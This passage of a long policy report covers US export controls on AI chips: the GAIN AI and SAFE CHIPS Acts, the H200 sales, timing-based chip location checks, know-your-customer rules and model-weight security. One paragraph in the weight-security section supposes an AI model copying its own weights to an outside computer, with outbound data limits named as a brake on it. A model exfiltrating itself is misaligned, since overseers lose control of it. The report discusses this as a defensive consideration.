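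Nvidia was wrong to treat the GAIN AI Act as the doomers' bill. Banks was one of the leading China hawks in Congress, and nothing in the bill concerns the dangers of advanced AI. The Republican senators Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick joined him as sponsors in November. All three, like Moolenaar, could want to keep chips from China without believing that AI might kill everyone.

Banks rejected the accusation on *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. "I don't know how anybody could be against this," he said, adding that there was "nothing more 'America First'" than keeping American chips from enemies who would use them against the United States. The Times reported that the campaign shocked Republicans who supported the bill.

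The "doomer" label was also strange for a policy meant to help American AI companies move faster, since people who fear losing control of AI might well have opposed it.

Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues that the administration's technology advisers attacked safety advocates so often because the attacks offended nobody important in the party, since there were "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". He was writing about David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, but the same reasoning could have appealed to Nvidia. It didn't hold for this bill, whose Republican sponsors took the insult as aimed at them.

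In any case, the motives of the bill's supporters had no bearing on whether American companies were waiting for chips.

### What the cloud companies stood to gain

As of October, none of the leading AI developers had made a formal public statement about the bill. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Transformer that companies were afraid to criticise Nvidia because it could "move you to the back of the line". Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, later supported the bill, as did Anthropic. investingLive reports that all three liked the exemption for trusted companies.

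Under the November bill, a trusted American company would no longer need a licence to put advanced chips in places such as the Middle East, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, it would have to:

- protect the chips against theft and diversion;
- keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States;
- have no more than 10 percent of its ownership in the hands of entities from countries of concern;
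- pass or attest to annual checks.

The Diffusion Rule had offered cloud companies something similar but limited how much they could build in any one country, which the GAIN AI Act did not. The Act would have spared Amazon and Microsoft, which build data centres all over the world, a good deal of paperwork and uncertainty. It would also have made it harder for Chinese cloud companies to buy the chips they needed to compete.

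Another clause exempted chips made "exclusively for internal use" from the certification. Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips for their own data centres, so the clause could have let them avoid a requirement that Nvidia would have had to meet. It is less clear whether a chip that Amazon rents to customers would count as being for internal use.

The exemption explains Microsoft's support better than a chip shortage does, given what Hood had told investors about having enough chips. Banks's September amendment did not include the exemption, but the House and Senate bills that followed both did. The sponsors may have added it to win over the cloud companies, although the texts alone are not enough to confirm that.

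Anthropic uses chips from Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia, which Transformer suggests made it more willing to annoy Nvidia. It would probably have benefited indirectly from an exemption for the companies that own its data centres. It also believed in export controls and had an interest in weaker Chinese competitors, both of which had been behind its support for the Diffusion Rule.

For people worried about AI security, the benefit of the exemption was that it would have given cloud companies a reason to guard their chips better. The risk was that it would also have let them send large numbers of chips abroad without officials reviewing each project.

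### Would the bill have caught harmless chips?

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, objected in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that the bill would restrict older chips that pose no threat to national security. His example was the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, evidently the H20.

The bill would have covered the H20, but only because of its memory bandwidth. One test applied to chips with a total processing performance of at least 2,400 and a certain density, and the H20 scores only 2,368 on performance. Another applied to any chip that could move 1,400 gigabytes a second in and out of memory, and the H20 moves 4,000.

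But a chip that complied with the 2023 limits could still be harmful, because they did not measure memory speed, the H20's main strength. Howell also described the chips at issue as "not otherwise restricted" for Chinese users, although the H20 had needed a licence since April, even after the July reversal.

Howell had a better argument when he called the bill protectionism. If the H20 would help China's military, it would do so whether or not an American company wanted to buy it first. Yet once American buyers had enough chips, the certification would have let Nvidia apply to sell China almost anything, including chips far better than the H20. The September amendment said that BIS should refuse licences for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, but only in a non-binding "sense of Congress" section, and the November bill left it out.

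The bill would therefore have worked as a security measure only while chips were scarce. That may have seemed good enough in 2025, when a strict reading of the backlog condition could have stopped most sales. But scarcity was a weak basis for a lasting policy, because chipmakers were trying to end it.

### How the provision left the defence bill

By late September, Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to remove the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). He thought keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. The senators left the measure in the Senate's defence bill, which passed by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October.

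Warren and ARI celebrated, but the vote was weak evidence of how many senators supported the chip measure, because it was one small part of a huge bill that most of them wanted to pass anyway. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) explains that the measure was in a package of amendments that leaders considered uncontroversial. The House had passed its own defence bill in September without any such provision, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the Senate's.

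The White House then stepped up its opposition. On 20 November, *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that officials were asking members of Congress to reject the measure. On 3 December, Huang met Trump and then, separately, Republican senators, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025). The same day, *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the measure out of the final text.

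Those meetings probably came too late to decide the matter. The White House had opposed the GAIN AI Act for more than two months, and leaving it out of the defence bill was easier than confronting Trump, whose signature that bill needed. Congress was still interested in restricting China, and the same defence bill limited American investment in Chinese technology, as MeriTalk notes. Those limits, however, did not take sales away from Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, and Huang had spent much of the year persuading Trump that its sales to China were good for the United States.

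### The H200 decision and the SAFE CHIPS Act

By then the administration was considering whether to let China buy the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance. On 4 December a group of Republican and Democratic senators, including the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, announced the SAFE CHIPS Act to prevent this. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to deny licences for any AI chip better than those it already allowed China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to buy. This requirement would have lasted 30 months, according to Asia Financial. After that, the department would have had to brief Congress a month before any rule change took effect.

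This was a much simpler proposal than the GAIN AI Act. A chip that was too powerful for China would stay off limits even if Nvidia had more than American customers wanted. The sponsors also replaced the "America First" argument about supply with an openly military one. Ricketts said that denying Beijing the best American chips was "essential to our national security".

Allen, of CSIS, supported the bill and disputed the idea that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. He said Beijing was determined to end that dependence whatever Washington did, and that the United States could choose only whether to sell China the means to make doing so "fast and convenient".

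Four days later, on 8 December, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. The SAFE CHIPS Act had not become law, so it could not stop him. Some Democrats also accepted the reasoning behind the sales. NOTUS reported that Ro Khanna, a California congressman, generally agreed with Trump's decision. Khanna thought China should not get the most advanced American chips but could have less powerful ones.

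The GAIN AI Act might have blocked the H200 sales if Congress had kept it. Huang had told investors in August that the H200 was sold out. If it still was, Nvidia could not have truthfully certified that it had no American backlog. In January 2026, BIS adopted a milder form of the idea in its H200 rules, which limited China to half the number of chips shipped to American users.

Nvidia kept lobbying after its victory and reported spending $1.29 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The bills it listed included the Chip Security Act and the new AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say in such sales.

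## 2024–2026: Chip location verification and other compute security measures

The GAIN AI Act and the SAFE CHIPS Act dealt with sales to China, and would have done little about a chip that an American company sells legally to a buyer in Malaysia but that ends up in Shenzhen. An export licence records a chip's intended destination, so BIS has to send one of its few inspectors to find out where the chip actually went. In 2024 researchers at the think tanks CNAS and IAPS proposed getting some of the evidence from the chip itself, and in May 2025 lawmakers put a version of the idea into the Chip Security Act. Since then people have argued mostly about how much such a check can prove and whether foreign customers would accept it.

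### How a chip can show where it is

The method most advocates favour works a bit like measuring the distance to a cliff by timing an echo:

1. The chipmaker stores a secret number, called a private key, in a protected part of each chip and keeps a matching public key on file.
2. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip uses its private key to turn that number into a digital signature, which it sends back.
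4. The server checks the signature against the public key and records how long the reply took.

The random number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply. The signature shows which chip replied, since no other chip holds the same key. The reply time sets a maximum distance to the chip, because no signal travels faster than light.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance d from the server in kilometres is at most:

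d ≤ (200 × t) / 2 = 100 × t

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. It cannot be in mainland China, because the nearest part, counting the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away. Even with a perfect radio link, which would carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, the limit would only rise to 1,500 km.

A slow reply proves much less. If the same chip takes 60 milliseconds to answer, it could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes nearly all of China. But it could also be in the next building, on a congested network or a cable route that runs through another country. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer, so only a fast reply can rule out China.

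CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* objects that people could fool the system with proxies, virtual private networks (VPNs) or artificial delays. An operator could indeed mislead a system that estimates distance from each delay and combines several estimates to fix a position, by adding delays until the chip seemed to be somewhere else. But the objection is weak against the method above, which uses each delay only to set a maximum distance, because all three tricks slow the reply and so can only raise that maximum.

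The method works less well close to China. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, which is possible only if the chip is nearby and has a direct connection. Countries like Vietnam would need landmarks very close to the data centres being checked.

The result also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it from a chip could answer from another machine, so the chip has to protect the key even from an attacker who owns the chip and can take it apart.

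### What CNAS and IAPS proposed

In January 2024, CNAS published the more ambitious proposal, *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Caleb Withers and Tim Fist. Fist later signed the July 2025 letter on the H20 for the Institute for Progress. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed building secure mechanisms into AI chips that could help enforce rules about their use. It noted that much of the technology already existed. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorised software off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that the chips in its data centres haven't been tampered with.

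The CNAS report focused on two main tools: remote attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic proof of some fact about itself, and an operating licence that the chip would need to keep working. It rejected secret monitoring and back doors, meaning hidden ways around a product's security. It also warned that manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, so the technology would need hardening before anyone relied on it in China.

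Later that year Aarne and Asher Brass made a narrower proposal for IAPS in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They recommended the timing method and thought existing chips such as the H100 could probably support it after an update to their firmware, the basic software that runs the hardware. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute, because AI chips have no receivers, satellite signals barely reach inside data centres, and a transmitter can imitate them.

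A timing system looks cheap. CSIS estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is $25,000 a year per server, roughly the price of one H100. Companies would also have to pay for audits, compliance staff and following up alerts.

In September 2026, CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a longer assessment by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It compares the timing method with other ways of locating chips, including inventory software, video inspections and having customers mail chips back for examination. It judges each method by its accuracy and security, and by whether officials can verify the result and repeat the check. The timing method and physical inspections did best. Timing is also cheaper than inspection and easier to extend to more chips.

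CSET still expected a "non-trivial cost" and thought policymakers had paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It saw the main benefits as leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund went further when it endorsed the Chip Security Act, calling location verification "a proven technology" that companies could deploy at scale. The components are proven, but nobody has shown that they work across millions of chips against owners who want to deceive the system.

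One of the main difficulties is how to handle chips that don't respond to location checks. CSIS notes that some data centres keep their machines offline for security, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run every chip they own. If a million American chips were abroad and 1 percent failed to respond in a given month for innocent reasons, BIS would have to account for 10,000 chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need about ten more employees to carry out the whole bill.

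The problem is probably more manageable than that suggests, because unresponsive chips would tend to be grouped together. A data centre where 2,000 chips have never responded is an obvious place to send an inspector. CSET recommends using signals to identify suspicious sites and sending inspectors to visit them.

Each check can also catch what the other misses. US prosecutors allege that one smuggling ring used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica that might pass a visual inspection still can't produce the right chip's signature.

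### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

A location check does not stop a chip from running. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips, was planning a bill to track chips and stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only tracking.

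Disabling diverted chips would do much more to stop smuggling than tracking them, because the chips would be worthless to the buyer. With tracking alone, the government may learn that chips have gone missing, prosecute the seller and stop further shipments, but the buyer keeps the chips.

Mistakes would be much more serious in a licensing system than in location verification. A location check that wrongly flagged a data centre in Warsaw would leave its managers with some questions to answer, whereas a licensing system that wrongly refused to renew its chips' licences would shut it down. An attacker who took control of the licensing system could shut down many data centres at once. Foreign buyers would also have to trust the US government not to use the power for other purposes. They had some reason for doubt, because in 2025 it had described the H20 restrictions as a negotiating chip.

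Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a revised version of the Act for the defence bill on 28 June 2026. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre chips that go to any foreign country or change hands there. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The options are:

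- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

An American company that chooses attestation must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept attestation for a data centre that Microsoft runs in Ireland but require signals from a new cloud company in Malaysia.

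Commerce would have 210 days to send Congress its recommendations, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to bring the requirement into force. It could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The obligations would apply to companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, but not to those that only manufacture them, such as TSMC.

The alternatives to a signal came in after the bill's introduction. An early text from the House Select Committee on the CCP defined a chip security mechanism without listing any, while a later draft on file with the House Rules Committee already included audits and company certifications. Other provisions became weaker too:

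| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms due | Within 180 days | Within a year | Within a year |
| Reporting suspected diversion or tampering to BIS | Mandatory | Mandatory | Commerce may require it |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within a year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Imposing stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

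The comparison between 2025 and March 2026 comes mostly from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a self-described non-expert who was about to join a PauseAI march. Rehman assumes that industry pressure explains the longer deadlines, which is plausible but unproven. The June text also changed "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include" one. This may be the most important change, because a location check is of little use to BIS if nobody has to report failures. The final version may differ, although Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that people familiar with the negotiations described the changes to the chip bills as minimal.

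Rehman also objects that the bill calls for periodic inspections but doesn't specify that they should be unannounced. An operator who knows the date can prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. Rehman also wants the record of chips to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. PauseAI makes the same argument for tracking chips, whereas the bill's sponsors talk about smuggling.

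Commerce could waive any of the requirements if, among other things, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are fairly demanding, but the department deciding whether to grant a waiver would be the same one that approved the H200 for China.

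Official cost estimates give little indication of what the industry would pay. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to cost BIS $12 million between 2026 and 2031, and expects its mandates to cost private companies less than a statutory threshold of $214 million a year. The second figure leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because a condition attached to an export licence does not legally count as a mandate.

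### Back doors and trust in American chips

Nvidia's best-known objection came in an August 2025 blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A kill switch lets someone disable a product remotely. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," the company said, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Any hidden access, however well intended, is a weakness that an attacker might find.

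Most security engineers would agree with this, but it isn't an objection to the bill's proposal. The timing check is not secret, and it gives the server no control over the chip. Huizenga's text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. It also does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

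The wording leaves some room for suspicion. Saying that a law does not direct an official to do something is weaker than forbidding it. The same text has Commerce study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips and lets it impose stronger mechanisms later. A foreign buyer could reasonably expect a location check to grow into something more intrusive, especially since one of the bill's co-sponsors has publicly said he wants that.

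China had already shown how a government might exploit such fears. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, shortly after the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the chip in China. The regulator cited claims by American experts that chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking, which the administration's AI Action Plan had called for.

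CSIS compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip, a device backed by the National Security Agency in the 1990s that would have given the US government access to encrypted communications. Foreign companies used the controversy to sell alternatives. CSIS warns that foreign chipmakers, particularly in Europe and Israel, could do the same if buyers see American chips as tools of American regulation.

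The comparison is only partly fair. Clipper was meant to let the government read people's messages, whereas a timing check reveals roughly where a machine is. Beijing summoned Nvidia although Congress had passed no tracking law, so dropping the bill would not have prevented the accusation. Beijing also had its own reasons to steer buyers towards Huawei. The worry about trust is more serious in places like the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where governments can still choose between American and Chinese suppliers. In the Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, industry executives similarly predict that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals of every kind.

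Supporters expect that if officials could check where chips were, they might approve larger sales to countries they now regard as risky. Huizenga's text asks Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips that carry security mechanisms. If this happened, the bill could increase the number of chips abroad, which would suit Nvidia but might disappoint supporters who hoped to slow AI development.

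### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That description hardly fits all of them, because inspections and company attestations are neither new nor untested, and the June text allows only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The objection makes more sense for signal-based methods alone. The association had a stronger case against the 2025 version, which gave companies six months. CSIS says that major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years. A firmware update would take much less time.

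In June, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. They called the requirements "technically feasible" and predicted faster approvals and larger sales, according to NBC News Clone's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, an adapted copy of an NBC News article. The signatories included Multibeam, Fortaegis and GeoComply, which checks customers' locations for betting and video companies. These companies know something about the technology but would probably gain business from the bill, so their letter is no more independent than the association's opposition.

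Evidence from companies with no stake in the bill would be more useful, and there is a little of it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres. Alphabet controls those buildings and has no reason to deceive itself, so this shows that the tracking works when the owner cooperates, which is easier than tracking chips that an owner wants to hide.

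In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could meet the bill's requirements. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

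The only source for this conversation is Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill. Even if his account is accurate, Nvidia's engineers may have meant only that they could estimate a chip's location, not that the check would be impossible to evade. But Nvidia had by then been promoting the idea to its customers for almost a year, which fits his account.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia designed it mainly to help data centre operators monitor performance. In May 2026 it made the tool, Fleet Intelligence, generally available and presented it as a way to oversee and optimise large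 numbers of chips (Nvidia, 2026).

Customers install a program on their servers that reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Anyone can inspect the program's code, and the program cannot switch a chip off. Participation was voluntary, so Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the program was unlikely to do much against smuggling.

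Nvidia began to change that in November 2026. By 6 November it had made the tool a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang was due to begin three days of congressional hearings and interviews, it extended the requirement to certain "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will use the tool to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips.

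This makes it hard for the industry to claim that location checks are infeasible, but it falls well short of the system CSET describes. The 100,000 chips are fewer than half the number in xAI's Colossus cluster alone. The tool works with Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it can cryptographically prove a chip's identity only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during an audit.

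Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest in running the system, because it would be checking on its own customers, and finding a large diversion could cost it sales and embarrass it in Congress. For this reason, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers. In October 2026 Nvidia was still playing down the problem, telling MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was tiny compared with the computing power China already had. If Nvidia believes this, it has little reason to look hard for diverted chips.

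### Checking who rents the chips

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. CSIS points out that an American university or a Chinese military contractor might be using a chip in Singapore. To find out which, someone has to ask the company renting it out.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a way of doing this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their clients are. Cloud companies would do the same for customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, and would keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Egan and Heim wanted to make export controls more precise and to give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI, so their scheme is one of the few measures in these campaigns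 that would also apply naturally to American developers.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report when foreigners used their services to train certain powerful models. It did not finish the rule before Biden left office. BIS addressed the problem again in its November 2026 rule, which set the limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers.

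That threshold is quite low. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second. If the customer used 40 percent of this capacity, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, it would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At the same rate, a customer at the BIS limit would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

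Nvidia has told neocloud customers to limit their Chinese clients to 49 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. If that means 49 percent of capacity, a company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times what the BIS rule allows without a licence.

A cloud company can do most of these checks without reading its customers' data, because it already knows how many chips each customer rents, for how long and who pays the bill. It is harder to establish whom the customer is acting for. A Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere, or split its work among several providers so that none sees the total. Checks will catch more of this if providers report to one authority that can compare their records, although this would also tell the government much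 more about who is using AI and for what.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate. On 30 November, Nvidia said it supported legislation of this kind.

### Protecting model weights and data centres

Safety organizations also want AI developers to guard their models and the buildings that house them, because a government that steals a model's weights does not need the chips used to train it.

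RAND published the standard reference on the subject, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. Sella Nevo and his co-authors identified 38 ways in which someone might steal weights, including bribing staff, breaking in through software and tampering with hardware before delivery. They then defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
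|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

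RAND advised developers to start by keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outsiders to attack their defences. No company could reach the highest security level at the time, and doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. China belongs in the last two rows of the table, which is a problem for the chip campaigns.

One of the more practical defences against the theft of model weights is to limit how fast data can leave a data centre. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up eight trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the company restricts outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing it. The limit hardly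 affects users, because a model's written answers are tiny compared with the model.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it adopted stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model. The protections were meant to defend against criminals and most other non-state attackers, and Anthropic said they did not cover the most sophisticated state operations. This is closer to SL3 than to SL5 on RAND's scale of security levels.

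Limits on outgoing data also address worries about losing control of AI, because they would slow a model trying to copy itself to a computer outside the company just as they would slow a human thief. Location checks don't protect against this, since they don't affect how a chip in an American data centre behaves.

Physical security matters too, because an attacker who can touch a server can do things that a remote hacker can't. Data centres can vet their staff, restrict access to the rooms with the most valuable machines and check new hardware for tampering. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, but most frontier models run in commercial data centres designed for low cost and quick construction.

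Earlier attempts to require or reward better security, in the Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act, failed. Stricter security also slows daily work, and a company that accepts this while its competitors do not may fall behind. Chip controls mostly burden Nvidia and its customers abroad, whereas securing model weights would burden the American developers that the controls are meant to keep ahead.

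## 2026: Three chip bills and the annual defence bill

In early December 2026, three chip bills reached the last stage of negotiations over the US defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the best AI chips to China, the Chip Security Act would make exporters keep track of their chips abroad, and the Match Act would press American allies to sell China fewer chipmaking machines. As of 4 December, none of the three was law, the negotiators had not published the final defence bill, and neither the House nor the Senate had voted on it.

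The year had begun with the Trump administration making it easier to sell chips to China.

### The January rule on the H200

The new policy of reviewing H200 exports to China case by case took effect on 15 January, about five weeks after Trump announced the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

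Some of the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule resembled the GAIN AI Act, which the administration had just helped to defeat. Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Chinese buyers had to screen their users, and exporters had to list any remote users from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The policy covered only chips already on sale in the United States, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit the limits, as it had with the H20.

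The rule still allowed sales to China of up to half the number of each chip shipped to American users. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, puts that limit at nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing records that a House committee released in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

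If all of these had been H200s, they would have matched the processing performance of about 5.9 million H20s. Chinese companies' orders for 1.3 million H20s in early 2025 had been enough to alarm Congress.

But none of the approved chips had shipped by May. American licensing terms caused some of the delay, and Beijing caused the rest by telling Chinese technology companies to pause their H200 orders. It then approved some purchases while reportedly making the companies buy Chinese chips as well. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

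Critics doubted the conditions would work if the chips did reach China. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS pointed out that a buyer could move chips elsewhere once they were there. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 controls, thought no policy could permit such sales and also protect national security. He wanted to end all AI chip sales to China.

In December Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House members that Chinese companies had been able to comment on the conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of his testimony. According to that summary, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits, and Teter explained their position on a call with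 US agencies. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. Still, BIS had issued the January rule without asking the American public for comments.

### Reviewing chip sales like arms sales

The AI Overwatch Act was the main response in Congress. Its House sponsor was Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee. Since 1976 presidents have had to notify Congress before approving major arms sales, and Mast wanted a similar procedure for chips.

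Khawam describes the version of 21 January, which divided chips into two groups. For chips like the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or certain other countries. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. For chips more powerful than the H200, the department would have to refuse every licence. To stop companies from designing around the limits, it would also have to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that was as powerful as those in the first group.

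The review procedure gives Congress little power in practice, because a president can veto a joint resolution and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale. The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. Even if they all voted together, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump.

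Khawam thinks the useful part of arms-sale review happens before the formal notice. The State Department confidentially tells the committees about a proposed sale, usually 20 to 40 days in advance, and a senior member can ask it to wait while they negotiate. This is only a custom, and the Commerce Department might not follow it for chips, so the flat ban on the best chips would probably have done more than the review.

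Some opponents argued that the bill intruded on the president's power over foreign affairs. Khawam finds this argument weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and the president controls exports under laws that Congress passed. Congress also set a close precedent in the defence bill for 1999, when it responded to worries about technology reaching China by moving control over commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

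The January text would have gone further than a review of future sales by cancelling existing licences and freezing new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. It also kept the GAIN AI Act's exemption for trusted American cloud companies.

### A Republican quarrel

Many of the bill's loudest critics were on Mast's side. The activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports her warning that if Democrats won the House, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, could approve chip sales to China. That misreads the bill, which would let Congress block a licence but not grant one. Jeffries supported the restrictions in November, after his party had won the House.

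About a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms within two days. Some used the same phrases, and two made the same typing error, a lowercase L in place of the "I" in "AI". The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had coordinated undisclosed paid political campaigns before. It did not establish who paid for this campaign, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions".

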